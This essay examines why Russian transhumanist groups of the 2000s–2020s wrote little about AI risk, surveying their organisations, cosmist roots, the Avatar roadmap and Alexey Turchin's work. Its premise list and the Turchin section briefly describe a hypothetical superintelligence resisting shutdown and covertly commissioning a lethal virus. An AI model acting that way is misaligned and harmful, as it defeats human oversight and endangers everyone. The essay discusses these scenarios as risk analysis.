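# Why post-Soviet transhumanism produced little concern about AI risk

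## Russian transhumanism and the question it leaves

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Post-Soviet transhumanism is the organised Russian-language movement for this, dating from the early 2000s. Its members froze their dead in the hope of later revival, planned artificial bodies, and looked forward to mind uploading, the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer or an artificial brain. They expected a great deal from machines but wrote little about the chance that very capable ones would escape human control. English-speaking transhumanists of the same years shared most of these hopes, and some of them founded the first organisations devoted to that danger.

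### The organisations

The Russian Transhumanist Movement formed in 2003. According to *Transhumanism as a Social Movement* (Cheremnykh and Gubanov, 2024), it grew out of the Russian Philosophical Society and is second in participants only to the World Transhumanist Association, the international body that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998. The Russian group belongs to that association as a collective member. Its public work started with a website called Bessmertie.ru, after the Russian word for immortality. From the beginning, the Movement leaned toward immortalism, the view that the first aim of technology is to end death, including one's own.

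KrioRus, a cryonics firm, came out of the same circle. It stores bodies and brains in liquid nitrogen, and its clients hope medicine will eventually be able to revive them. RFE/RL and The Moscow Times' *Frozen brains awaiting their resurrection day* both date its founding to 2005, while the Lifeboat Foundation's *Valerija Udalova (Pride)* gives 2003. In ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, Valeria Pride, who runs the firm, says that eight people registered it after a seminar in 2006, though a colleague had kept the brain of the first Russian patient since 2003. She put the number of human patients at 106 in 2026. Fight Aging!'s *A Discussion with the KrioRus Founders* (2016) names Pride and the futurologist Danila Medvedev as heads of both KrioRus and the Movement, and presents cryonics as the first step in a larger campaign against death.

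The 2045 Initiative, known in Russia as "Russia 2045", is younger and was for a time much more vocal. Dmitry Itskov, a media entrepreneur, founded it in February 2011. *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) lists its two main projects as moving a person's personality to a non-biological carrier and extending life to the point of immortality. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) reports his first target, robots controlled directly by the brain by 2020. A living human brain inside an artificial body was to follow by 2025, an artificial brain with a transferred personality by about 2035, and a body made of light by 2045. The first two dates have passed. Paralysed people have moved robotic arms through brain implants, but the complete robot body Itskov wanted is not in general use, and nobody has kept a human brain alive inside a machine.

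The two campaigns competed for attention, but Polyakova (2015), in *Social Practices of Russian Transhumanism*, observes that both declared immortality as their goal. The Movement put cryonics first, while Russia 2045 promised "cybernetic" immortality. Polyakova is hostile to the groups and thinks their real aims were publicity and income, but her account of their declared aims agrees with what they said about themselves.

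### Cosmism

Many writers trace these ambitions to Cosmism, a Russian current of thought from the late 19th century that gives humanity the task of mastering nature, defeating death and settling space. Filosofia's *Cosmism* summarizes it as "active evolutionism", the belief that the human mind can and must regulate and transform the laws of nature. The librarian and philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) founded Cosmism, and he called humanity's joint duty to raise all the dead by scientific means the "common task". The art journal e-flux distinguishes a religious branch from a natural-scientific one, whose members included the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky.

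The name "cosmism" came much later than the thinkers, whom Soviet intellectuals grouped under it in the 1970s, as The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* recounts. The leading cosmists had no common political programme and often held opposite political views, as Aleksandrov points out in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*. So "cosmism" explains little unless one specifies which cosmist and which idea. Transhumanists are also not the only people who claim cosmism. The Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank close to the Russian government, presents it as Russia's answer to transhumanism, which the club regards as Western and godless.

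### The argument for AI risk

AI risk here means the danger that AI systems more capable than people will pursue their own goals and escape human control. It is one kind of existential risk, meaning a risk that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. The standard argument for taking it seriously has four premises.

1. Machines can surpass us. Nothing makes human ability the ceiling for thinking systems, so engineers may one day build machines that plan, invent and persuade better than any person.
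2. They will act on goals of their own. Such a machine picks its own steps towards an end, without waiting for an order at each one. It need not be conscious or rebellious, and a goal that its builders gave it by mistake counts as well.
3. Those goals may not match ours. Skill in reaching an end does not make the end a good one, and builders who can describe what they want only roughly may get something else.
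4. People cannot count on keeping control. A system that outthinks its operators might foresee their attempts to correct it, and would have a reason to resist a shutdown that kept it from its goal.

The argument needs all four premises, so anyone who firmly rejects one of them can stop worrying. Milder doubts also add up. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a one in sixteen chance. That may still be far too high when everyone is at risk, but it is easy to see how someone with doubts at each step could dismiss the conclusion.

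A fifth, practical premise is that someone can usefully act now. A person might accept the danger and still think it too distant, or too far beyond anyone's influence, to spend a career on. One reply is that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an early example: the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities so that wars of aggression would no longer benefit the attacker.

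Russian transhumanists were badly placed to deny that machines can surpass us. A computer that runs an uploaded mind is already that mind's equal, and faster hardware would run it faster. If something in their outlook blocked the argument for AI risk, it was more likely their idea of what an advanced machine is. People may see such a machine as a body in which they will live on, or as a tool that is dangerous only through its users or its faults. The argument for AI risk depends on seeing the machine as a separate agent whose goals may conflict with ours.

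### How little is little?

The Russian movement felt some concern about the dangers of technology. In its mission statement, which Cheremnykh and Gubanov reproduce, the Movement warns of the "potential danger of uncontrolled development of super-technologies" and says that humanity will perish if people do nothing. It does not specify which technologies, and its remedy is to build a splendid future together. At least one figure in the movement, the futurologist Alexey Turchin, wrote about global catastrophe at length.

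Russians raised plenty of objections to transhumanist machines, but these should not be mistaken for worry about AI risk. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, warned in 2022 of a surrogate human being that might eventually replace the real one. The philosopher Pavel Tishchenko, whom Polyakova cites, thought that a plan to move everybody into artificial bodies looked much like building a totalitarian society. Both men feared what people would do to themselves and to one another.

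The transhumanists had fears of their own, including that development would be too slow and that people would harm AIs. In Realnoe Vremya's *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic*, Medvedev warns that if development is slow, everything will die and collapse. Pride, who now talks regularly with an AI copy of a dead colleague, told ForkLog that society needs automatic payment contracts so that nobody can "kill" such a copy over an unpaid server bill.

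The narrower claim to test is that there was little concern, meaning that AI risk took up a small part of what the movement wrote, organised and paid for, and a smaller part than it did among English-speaking transhumanists. The survey by Cheremnykh and Gubanov gives a rough first indication. The foreign organisations it describes include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which works on existential risk from AI, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in 2002 partly to study the dangers of molecular manufacturing. The Russian examples are a circle of Fedorov's followers active since 1993, a rejuvenation programme of 1999, the Movement, and Russia 2045 with its party and clubs. None of the Russian examples focuses mainly on a technological danger. But this is a count of organisations, in a short article by two authors who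 favour a moderate transhumanism, and it could miss even a prolific writer on the subject who worked alone.

### Five explanations

The explanation closest to the movement's own plans is that its members saw machines as bodies for people. Itskov wanted a wholly artificial body, an "avatar", into which a person's consciousness would move, and he stressed that he did not want a cyborg, part flesh and part machine. If the mind inside the machine is a person's, its goals are that person's too, and the question of what goals the machine might have hardly comes up. *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein, 2015), an ethnographic study of the movement, describes disputes over the immortal body and what counts as a person, as one would expect among people who think of machines this way.

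Cosmist faith in common progress would have affected the same premises in a different way. If reason, morality and mastery of nature advance together, a more intelligent mind should also be more moral. Krasnikov (2022), in *The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism as a Theoretical Basis of the Modern Transhumanist Movement*, compares the core concepts of the two traditions and finds that cosmists treated directed evolution as good in itself, while transhumanists also stress control over the process. Because this comparison is based on texts, it does not establish whether living Russian transhumanists held the cosmist view.

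Soviet technocratic optimism, the belief that experts and planning can direct any technology to good ends, is relevant to the premise about control. Some of the movement's leaders had a Soviet technical education, including Pride, who finished her physics degree in Moscow in 1984.

The remaining two explanations have no bearing on whether the four premises are true. One is that Russian readers were distant from the English-language debate, so the argument reached them late or in pieces, and people do not worry about an argument they have not encountered. The other is that if the movement's patrons wanted to fund work on immortality, its ablest members had good reason to spend their time on that.

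| Explanation | Premise weakened | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Machines seen as bodies for people | Machines will have goals of their own; these may not match ours | Writers on uploading discuss identity and copying. Worry appears where they discuss AI with no person inside. |
| Cosmist faith in common progress | The goals may not match ours | Unworried authors give cosmist reasons. Close followers of Fedorov worry less than other transhumanists. |
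| Soviet technocratic optimism | People cannot count on keeping control | Soviet authors treat thinking machines as tools. Engineers outside the movement are just as calm, and younger members less so. |
| Distance from the English-language debate | None in particular; the whole argument is missing | Concern follows translations and personal contacts. Readers of English worry first. |
| Patrons who wanted immortality | Someone can usefully act now | Paid projects leave AI risk out and unpaid authors take it up. Topics shift when the funder changes. |

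No study appears to have tested the five explanations against one another, and they are hard to separate. Cosmism and the vessel view, for example, both predict calm about the goals machines will have. Attitudes toward an AI that nobody has uploaded into could distinguish the two, because only cosmism gives a reason to be calm about such an AI.

A harder problem is that whatever caused the gap must differ between the two movements. Western transhumanists also wanted immortality and hoped to upload their minds, and the American cryonics organisation Alcor is decades older than KrioRus. The vessel view can explain Russian calm only if it was stronger in Russia, or if transhumanists there did not also see the machine as a rival.

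Russian transhumanists cannot have been completely cut off from their Western counterparts. Russia 2045 listed Bostrom, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, among its experts, and Sandberg, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, spoke at its New York congress in June 2013. But listing Bostrom is weak evidence that anyone read his arguments, and Itskov said in the Singularity Weblog interview *Dmitry Itskov* that at the start he did not even know the concept of the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding.

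The members wanted immortality as much as the patrons did, which complicates the explanation from patronage. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein, who spent a year and a half among Russian transhumanists, told Kuchinov in the interview *Anya Bernstein* that they put survival ahead of the future because, unless they work on longer life, everyone now living is certain to be dead within a hundred years. Someone who reasons like that doesn't need a patron to steer him away from AI risk. Itskov was also short of patrons himself. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) describes his letter offering immortality to the 1,266 people on the Forbes list of the world's billionaires and urging them to fund the research. In March 2013 he admitted to Fortune that he had been naive to expect everyone to be interested. Showing that money had an effect of its own would require finding people who worried about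 AI while unpaid and stopped once they were funded, or the reverse.

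## What Russian transhumanists wrote about dangerous machines

Russian transhumanists wrote a good deal about AI, mostly as a means of living longer. The risk of AI escaping human control hardly comes up in their programmes and congress agendas. The main exception is Alexey Turchin, who has been active in the movement since 2007 and has spent years writing about how humanity might die out.

### Programmes and congresses

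Russia 2045 set itself three main tasks, according to Cheremnykh and Gubanov: to turn Russia into a world centre for planning a technological breakthrough, to open an international research centre that would create an artificial body and prepare people to move into it, and to find and support the most promising projects. None of these tasks involved checking whether a technology was safe. Itskov's forecasts also gave little reason for safety research. He expected that people would live in several bodies at once and that crime and every kind of conflict, including conflict between states, would disappear in the age of "neo-humanity".

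The initiative held its first congress in Moscow in February 2012. *Global Future 2045 International Congress* (2012), a blog's copy of the speaker list, gives the titles of 44 talks. Only one title raises the possibility of machines taking over. Eric Chaisson, an American astrophysicist, called his talk "Will Si-based Machines Dominate C-based Humans in 2045?" (Si is silicon and C is carbon). Russian speakers covered space travel, energy supplies, "cosmic consciousness" and the control of humanlike robots by brain signals, and Danila Medvedev spoke on "The Possibility of Building a Utopia". Bostrom and Sandberg sent video greetings. The list describes Sandberg's work on global catastrophic risks, so the organisers probably knew the field existed.

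Titles are weak evidence of what the speakers said, though. The word "immortality" also appears in just one of the 44, even though immortality was the initiative's declared goal. Several other talks were clearly about it, including one by the neuroscientist Randal Koene on emulating a whole brain in a computer and one on the initiative's own "Avatar" project. The political writer Maxim Kalashnikov may likewise have said something about AI in his talk, "Singularity-2045 or a New Dark Age". Still, the list shows that the organisers did not make the danger of AI a subject of its own.

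The preliminary programme for the following year's conference in New York, reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *Global Future 2045* (2013), does not list dangerous machines among its seven themes either. Three themes are the first three stages of Itskov's plan for artificial bodies. The others are the challenges facing civilization, "evolutionary transhumanism", consciousness, and the meeting of science with spiritual traditions. Every machine in the programme is either operated by a person or meant to have a person inside it. *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York* calls the long-term survival of the species "paramount", then turns immediately to the question of what humanity should become.

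In March 2013 the organisers and their speakers wrote to Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, asking him to support the Avatar project. Their press release, Global Future 2045's *22 Leading Scientists, Technologists, Entrepreneurs and Spiritual Leaders Issue Open Letter* (2013), describes worsening ecological, political, economic and "anthropological" crises, along with wars, pollution and a loss of values. According to the release, humanity had to choose between sliding into "global degradation" and adopting a new model of development. It presents technology as a large part of the solution and does not mention AI among the threats. Yet the signatories included Sandberg and Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who was trying to build machines with general intelligence.

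One Russian signatory was the philosopher David Dubrovsky, who co-chairs the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of artificial intelligence. He had as much professional reason to worry about AI as anyone in Russia 2045. But in *Biological Roots of the Anthropological Crisis*, he calls ecology the key to all global problems and warns that human activity is destroying the conditions for human life.

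The *Roadmap to Immortality*, an English-language poster covering 2015 to 2030, gives the clearest picture of AI as a helper. It is unsigned but probably came from Moscow's life-extension activists. It divides the work into fifteen strands, including cryonics, cloning, brain transplantation and AI. The AI strand includes an "AI-doctor", a "robot-scientist", the merging of AI with a human being, and finally a "Super AI, surpassing human ability" that finds new ways to extend life. In the cryonics strand, Super AI also helps to reconstruct the minds of the dead.

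The poster does address danger, with entries for road deaths, suicide, war and bioterrorism, and one in which humanity unites to prevent global catastrophes. AI appears as a safeguard, in portable systems that protect their owners from outside threats. The poster also assumes that machines can surpass people, which is the first premise of the argument for AI risk. But it presents Super AI as a very good medical researcher, and no entry deals with keeping it under control.

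The Russian Transhumanist Movement's warning about "super-technologies" is therefore the closest thing to an official expression of concern, and it applies as much to engineered viruses or self-copying nanomachines as to AI.

### Danila Medvedev's change of subject

In 2010, Danila Medvedev published an open letter to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, about the country's technological future. The two men share their initials, and Danila addressed the letter to "President D.A. Medvedev from Citizen D.A. Medvedev."

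He knew Bostrom's work by 2003, when he published a critique of Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation. His biography in Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* records the critique, and the aims it lists do not include controlling AI. He wants a system of global governance with a transhumanist agenda, and immortality for everyone through head transplants, life-support systems and cryonics. He also wants software that helps people think about very complex problems, and in 2012 he co-founded a company, NeyroKod, to build it.

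He wanted Russia to freeze a million people a year through cryonics. He told Vechnaya Molodost (2017), a Russian site on life extension, that ancient Egypt had built pyramids only for pharaohs, and that his task was to build them for everyone. Judging by her plea for AI copies of the dead, Valeria Pride worried more about what people might do to such machines than about what the machines might do to people.

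Medvedev's tone had changed by 2025. In *Humans First*, a talk to Russian sociologists, Medvedev (2025) said that the question of who will win, human or machine, would be on the agenda within 10 to 15 years and that people should prepare now. He complained that the public debate covered only chatbots in schools and lost office jobs. Hardly anyone, he said, discussed whether AI would replace the members of the Academy of Sciences, and people only joked about it replacing heads of state and company bosses.

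His remedy was an urgent project to find people with a high capacity for thought and make them superintelligent. He admitted that this was risky and frightening, but he preferred it to strong AI (AI with at least the general ability of a person) that belongs to Meta, Google and Microsoft and works for their goals. On this account, the machine does what its owners want, and the danger comes from who owns it.

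Medvedev goes further in one passage, saying that if people fail to understand how their own society works, they will have to leave the matter to AI, and then nothing good awaits them. This could be the beginning of an argument about machines with goals of their own, but he moved on to his proposal without explaining what the AI would do. He had been working on software to strengthen human thinking since 2012, but he and a co-author first presented "Humans First" as an alternative to strong AI in February 2024, when chatbots were already widely discussed. The proposal therefore does not show that fear of AI had been driving him for years.

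### How far one can count

Artificial bodies, brains, cryonics and ageing rank far ahead of AI risk in the documents, though the ranking is too rough to express in percentages. Most of the documents are agendas, posters and press releases, which understate whatever private worry there was because people trying to attract investors and volunteers don't usually begin with a project's catastrophic risks. The members' real arguments would be in sources like the Movement's mailing list, which the hostile wiki article *Russian Transhumanist Movement* cites, or in discussions of the separate manifesto that the Russian journal article *Transhumanism* lists in its references.

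The size of the movement is another difficulty. The same wiki article gives a guess of at most 100 active participants and describes Medvedev and Pride as the only active leaders. The writer plainly dislikes them both, but if the guess is roughly right, "what the movement thought" was largely what a few people thought. One serious writer on existential risk among 100 activists is not a low rate. At that rate the World Transhumanist Association, with about 6,000 members, would have had 60 such writers. But Russia 2045 had 47,701 supporters in February 2024, by Cheremnykh and Gubanov's count, and one writer among that many is a very low rate. Neither ratio should carry much weight, because supporters on a list are not comparable to people who turn up to meetings.

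### Alexey Turchin

The one serious writer on dangerous machines was Alexey Turchin, born in Moscow in 1973 and not to be confused with the Soviet-born cyberneticist Valentin Turchin. He studied physics and art history at Moscow State University. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, he has worked at the Science for Life Extension foundation in Moscow since 2010. He was the movement's chief authority on the risks of human extinction, and his book *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* made the subject available to anyone who read Russian.

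Turchin accepts all four premises of the argument for AI risk. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* describes his view as of about 2022. He expected the attack to come from a young superintelligence, already far cleverer than people. It might act without robots. In one of his scenarios, the AI pays employees of a DNA-synthesis company to do small, innocent-looking jobs and combines the results into a lethal virus. He thought this would probably not happen within 100 years but could happen in ten.

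His response was an open letter, which he keeps updating, to the AI itself. It makes five kinds of argument.

1. Killing people is against the AI's interests. Whatever its goal is, it has a better chance of reaching it with human cooperation.
2. The AI cannot be sure that its world is real. It may be inside a simulation in which people are testing how kind it is, so it would be safer to behave well.
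3. Some philosophical problems are so hard that they may stop the AI altogether. Turchin calls these "philosophical landmines" and keeps them in reserve.
4. There is a "great universal deal" among minds, much like the one in families, where parents care for children who later care for their own. If the AI ever meets alien AIs, they will judge it by how it treated the people who made it.
5. People are worth more alive than as raw material. A human body contains few useful atoms, but the AI could study human history in simulations to learn what kinds of civilization it is likely to meet in space.

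The first, second and fourth arguments work by changing what the AI expects to gain, so they do not require it to be good. This matters because a good AI would not need the letter. The arguments work only if the AI is still unsure whether it is in a simulation or whether aliens are watching, which may be why Turchin addresses a young AI.

Proto.life asked two sceptics about the letter. The physicist Stephen Holler objected that Turchin assumes software can understand a text as people do. Language models now read and discuss such letters, which weakens this objection. Holler also doubted the landmines, arguing more convincingly that an AI that wants to keep growing would not let a puzzle stop it. Paul Shepherd, who runs a chatbot company, thought ten years was unrealistic and said the humans building AI now are the ones who need persuading.

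Turchin himself gave the AI only about a 1% chance of turning friendly, but a letter takes little effort to write. If the chance of a hostile superintelligence ever appearing is also just 1%, the letter would have a one in ten thousand chance of saving about eight billion people, or 800,000 lives on average. Both numbers are close to guesses, and Shepherd could reply that Turchin would do more good by spending the same hours on the engineers. Still, the calculation shows why someone who takes extinction seriously might spend years on a plan that he expects to fail.

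### Four plans for not dying

Turchin is also an immortalist. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* lists his four plans in order. Plan A is to defeat ageing. Plan B is cryonics, for those who die before Plan A succeeds. Plan C is digital immortality, which means collecting enough data about a person for a future AI to rebuild them, and Turchin has been recording his own life for this purpose. Plan D relies on the idea that reality keeps branching into many versions, so a person always goes on living in some branch. It requires no work, and nobody knows how to test it.

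Plan C depends on a friendly superintelligence. Turchin regards death as a loss of information, above all about how the cells of a particular brain were connected. He proposes that an AI could simulate the whole of human history from DNA samples, written records, archaeology and memories, recover every person who ever lived, and move each of them into an afterlife that suits them. His idea of resurrecting everyone comes from Fedorov. He also worries that the simulated people would suffer all over again and that nobody asked for their consent.

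In a 2019 talk to the Association, he argued that benevolent superintelligences would far outnumber malevolent ones across the universe. One can believe this and still fear the particular one that people may build on Earth. He evidently remained worried, even though his argument implies that some distant AI might eventually restore humanity after extinction.

Turchin does not fit several of the proposed explanations well. He follows Fedorov, wants to live forever, and hopes to go on living inside a machine, yet he still thinks machines could kill people. So none of these beliefs is enough by itself to stop a person from worrying about AI. They might still make worry less likely, but one man's example can't show whether they do.

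### The prevention of everything

AI was only one of Turchin's subjects. In a 2018 article on preventing global catastrophes, he complained that people had proposed plenty of ideas without putting them in any order. He sorted them with the same scheme he used for immortality. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe and Plan B is to survive it. Each plan has five stages, which makes a grid of ten boxes: analysis, planning, funding, small-scale action and large-scale action. He compared the methods in the boxes by asking how likely each was to work, whether it would be ready in time, what else the effort could have achieved, and what new dangers it might create.

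Between June 2018 and September 2019, Turchin wrote ten posts for the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. They covered an even wider range of subjects, including asteroids, giant hurricanes, solar flares, falling oxygen levels and the possibility of a sudden break in the fabric of the universe. None of the ten is mainly about AI. Given the letter, this reflects the blog more than his priorities, but a Russian reader who discovered him there would have encountered AI as one risk among many.

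The last of these posts, *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019* (Turchin, 2019), introduced his newsletter on existential risks in Russia. In it, he argued that Russia was unusually prone to technological disasters because it combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk. He put its rate of air and car accidents at ten times that of developed countries. He wrote that most work on preventing existential risks was being done in the West, especially the US, the UK and Sweden, and he feared that good policies there would not help if the catastrophe began elsewhere.

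The first issue of Turchin's newsletter had seven news items. Two were about military accidents, a fire on a nuclear submarine and an explosion during work on a nuclear-powered missile. Two were about the environment, one was about biological weapons, and one was about the death of Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who searched for alien civilizations. Only one was about AI, specifically the state-owned bank Sberbank and the government's AI strategy. Turchin had published seven issues by the end of 2020. Much of the newsletter that year was about the pandemic, though the autumn issue covered AI more, including a Russian language model and Vladimir Putin's view that people would stay in control of machines.

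In all of these issues, Turchin reported what banks, generals and politicians had done. If a Russian transhumanist group had been working on AI risk, his newsletter would have been the natural place to announce it. In 2019 he was writing it in English for a Western public and publishing it on English-language forums, apparently expecting that readers interested in human extinction would be abroad.

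He has since become more worried about AI. He now thinks that superintelligence will probably arrive soon and that its goals will probably conflict with human ones. One of his proposals is to send radio warnings towards the Andromeda galaxy. He hopes that a young AI would treat people better if it were unsure who might be listening, though he doesn't expect anyone to come to the rescue. He is also continuing Plan C by using large language models to build models of individual minds.

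### One writer and no institution

Russian transhumanists had a colleague, Turchin, who was explaining the danger in Russian, so never having heard of it can't explain how little they worried about it. It is much harder to say how many of them read him and whether they thought he was right.

The movement's small size only partly explains why no institution grew up around Turchin. The same few people founded a cryonics firm, a political party and several clubs, and organised a congress with 1,500 participants. But a cryonics firm has customers, who pay for something they hope to benefit from. Research on AI risk has none, because people would benefit from it whether or not they paid. It needs donors, a government or people willing to work unpaid, as Turchin perhaps did for part of the time.

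Some Russians outside the movement did begin to meet to discuss AI safety. In the summer of 2018 the software engineer Ash Vardanian gave an interview on the subject at a St Petersburg meetup for readers of LessWrong, the English-language forum where much of the debate about AI risk took place. He later published the interview as Vardanian (2025), in *Building AI Safely*. The interviewer came from the Russian society for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the occasion was an upcoming summer school on AI in Prague. The people involved seem to have reached the subject through foreign networks, with no sign of KrioRus or Russia 2045. This evidence covers only one evening in one city, and there may have been transhumanists in the audience.

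## Machines as future bodies for people

Alexey Turchin feared machines even though he hoped to live on inside one. Most of his colleagues shared his hope but not his fear, perhaps because they expected every advanced machine to have a person inside it. The plans of the 2045 Initiative are the best place to check this explanation, because they specify who will be inside the machines.

### The four avatars

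For a Moscow seminar in October 2012, Timur Shchukin, the psychologist who coordinated Russia 2045, summarised the movement's plans. In the summary, which the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on AI methodology (2012) sent out with its agenda, he defines the goal as a "universal carrier" for a particular human personality and consciousness. The movement called this carrier an Avatar and planned to develop it in four stages.

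| Stage | Target date | The machine | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | 2020 | A humanlike robot under remote control through a brain–computer interface | The operator, whose body is elsewhere |
| Avatar B | 2025 | A robot with life support for a human brain | The person whose brain it carries |
| Avatar C | 2035 | An artificial brain that takes on someone's personality | The person who has moved in |
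| Avatar D | 2045 | A body of controllable matter or light | The same person, in a better body |

David Peins, who runs a robotics education company, attended the 2013 New York congress. In Robohub's *Dreaming of Robot Avatars* (2013), he writes that the roadmap described each stage by the subject in control, the vessel, and the means of control. So the organisers had considered who would control the machine, and they named a human at every stage.

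This is plainly right for Avatar A, a robot roughly as dangerous as the person steering it. Shchukin told the 2012 Moscow congress that the robot would look exactly like a person and have greater abilities (Tuchina, 2012, *International Congress "Global Future 2045"*). He planned separate work on the robot, the interface and the operator, because steering such a complex system directly with the brain is very hard. New Atlas' *"Avatar" project aims for human immortality by 2045* names disabled people as likely first users, followed by people in dangerous jobs and rescue work.

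Avatar B contains a human brain, so the agent is again a person. The Moscow Times (2013) described it as "a robot prosthesis that can replace an ailing, perhaps dying body". Alexander Kaplan, a neurophysiologist in the movement's founding group, told the Moscow congress that brain cells mostly die because the organs that supply them fail. He thought the cells might easily live for 200 to 300 years with better support.

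Avatar C replaces the brain itself. Researchers would work out how the brain functions, build a computer model of it, and find a way to move a personality into the model. David Dubrovsky based this step on a principle he calls the isofunctionalism of systems, which holds that the same set of functions can run on materials with different physical properties. He gave the congress the example of an artificial tooth, which does the same job as a natural one in a different material. He saw no theoretical limit to such replacements, so he concluded that the processes behind a person's inner life could also run on something other than a living brain.

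At the Avatar D stage, only the body changes. It might be made of tiny robots and take any shape, or be made of light and walk through walls. Itskov wrote that humanity would then "eventually become a new species", but he still called it humanity.

### Glushkov and Valentin Turchin

Shchukin described technical progress as "organ projection", in which people hand over the functions of their bodies and minds to technology. Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982), who ran a large institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, had described technology in a similar way decades earlier. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.) According to *Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022), he thought of the computer as strengthening the brain, as a hammer strengthens the hand and a microscope the eye. On this view the machine does not compete with people, though Glushkov knew that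 it could outdo them. He estimated that managing the Soviet economy in the mid-1970s took about 10<sup>16</sup> mathematical operations a year. A person without a machine can do about a million a year, so the job would have needed ten billion people.

It is less clear whether Glushkov also wanted to preserve minds in computers. According to New East Digital Archive, the cosmist desire for "a kind of synthetic immortality" captivated him, as it did the engineers of the Soviet space programme. That single remark, in a magazine article about his planned computer network, is thin evidence that he had a theory of uploading. The comparisons to a hammer and a microscope are better documented, and they fit the view of the machine as a tool.

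The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin left a much fuller record of his views. In October 1989 he and the American systems scientist Cliff Joslyn wrote Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which describes a human being as a certain way of organising matter, with several levels of control and consciousness at the highest. On this view, a person can survive a change of material, perhaps even a complete one, if the organisation is preserved. They expected people to connect their nervous systems directly and form immortal "super-beings". Extra years alone did not appeal to Turchin, who in *Will for immortality* (1991) called an eternity of the same actions and feelings a nightmare.

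The manifesto predicts that only a small part of humanity will join the super-beings. It calls everyone else "human plankton", says they will be unable to compete, and describes the whole cosmos as the "battlefield". It adds that the immortals might one day differ from present-day people as much as people differ from viruses. A founding text of cybernetic immortality thus describes ordinary humans losing a contest with far more capable beings, but those beings are former people, and the manifesto sides with them. Russia 2045 knew the text and listed it as material for discussion on the agenda for its 2012 seminar.

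They did worry that integration might crush individual freedom, as totalitarian states had. They answered that cells keep performing their own functions when they join into a body. This analogy may not be very reassuring, because bodies also kill billions of their own cells every day.

*Cybernetic Immortality*, a later Principia Cybernetica text by Joslyn, Turchin and Francis Heylighen, describes another way to survive. A computer learns to anticipate its user's every reaction. User and computer "merge", and when the user dies, the computer part carries on "as if nothing had happened". The person and the program are separate at first, and they become one being only because *Cybernetic Immortality* treats the distinction between them as meaningless by then. But a program that predicted its user perfectly in everyday life could still act quite differently from the user in a situation the user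 never faced, and after the user's death nobody would be there to notice the difference.

### From vessel to unconcern

In these plans, the most capable minds of the future will be people who have moved onto machines and kept their goals. That leaves little reason to worry about AI, because there will be no machine goals that could conflict with human ones, and humans will not lose control if the minds running on the machines are human. Itskov told Digital Trends that he imagined the move as something like surgery, in which a person would go under anaesthetic and then wake up to feel "himself in the new body".

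The plan also made machines look like a rescue from coming crises. Shchukin warned that ecological, energy and other crises would bring civilisation into a phase of "dynamic chaos" by mid-century, followed by either ruin or a new level of development. The astrophysicist Alexander Panov told the Moscow congress that each phase in the history of life and civilisation had lasted about a third as long as the one before. Phases that shrink at this rate add up to a finite time. After a phase of 300 years, for example, all later phases together last only 150 (100, then 33, then 11, and so on). Panov's series reaches its limit around the middle of this century. He called that point a singularity, but he meant a pile-up of crises, and he needed only the dates of past phases to calculate it.

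Dubrovsky thought cybernetic immortality could guarantee the survival of civilisation, and someone who believes this will see the danger as building the machines too slowly.

Speakers at the congress did discuss dangers. Maxim Kalashnikov feared "new barbarians" and a capitalism that drops any project without a quick profit. The co-chair Barry Rodrigue asked for global rules on innovation and singled out genetic engineering and nanotechnology as fast and destructive. Nanotechnology was also supposed to supply one of the bodies for Avatar D, so at least one speaker feared a technology even though people planned to live in it.

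### Minds with nobody inside

This reasoning doesn't rule out AI risk, because even if some advanced machines are people, others may not be, and the argument for risk requires only one that is not. The principle about the artificial tooth strengthens this objection, since if minds can run on any suitable material, an engineer could build a mind that never belonged to a person.

On the project's own timetable, a working artificial brain would have existed for about 14 years before any person moved into one. Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky, who led the project's work on reverse-engineering the brain, told the Moscow congress that his group would analyse the experimental data in 2013, work out the principles in 2014, and have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015. He expected a full-scale working model, probably by 2021. Itskov's date for moving a personality into an artificial brain was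 2035. The 2021 date passed without a working model. New Atlas did mention the side effect, listing a humanlike AI among the results of the third stage, next to new ways of restoring memories.

At the congress, the cosmonaut Sergei Krichevsky proposed building robotic doubles of real cosmonauts and sending them into dangerous parts of space first. Each double would stay in contact with its human partner and gradually take on that person's personality and consciousness. At first, the double would be mostly machine and far from Earth. It would have to make many decisions alone, since a radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars. In Tuchina's account, Krichevsky presents this as a scenario for conquering the "Great Cosmos", and she records no one asking what an unfinished double might do.

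Dubrovsky is the best test, because he knowingly wrote about minds that have no subjective experience. The agenda for the 2012 seminar also includes his essay *Cybernetic Immortality. Fantasy or Scientific Problem?*. In it he rejects the simplest version of uploading, copying all the information in the brain onto a chip, which the engineer Alexander Bolonkin had promised by 2020. Dubrovsky replies that this would no more create a person than writing the same information in a book would. In his view, a person needs "subjective reality", the quality of experience that stops in dreamless sleep, and this depends on how the brain organises itself.

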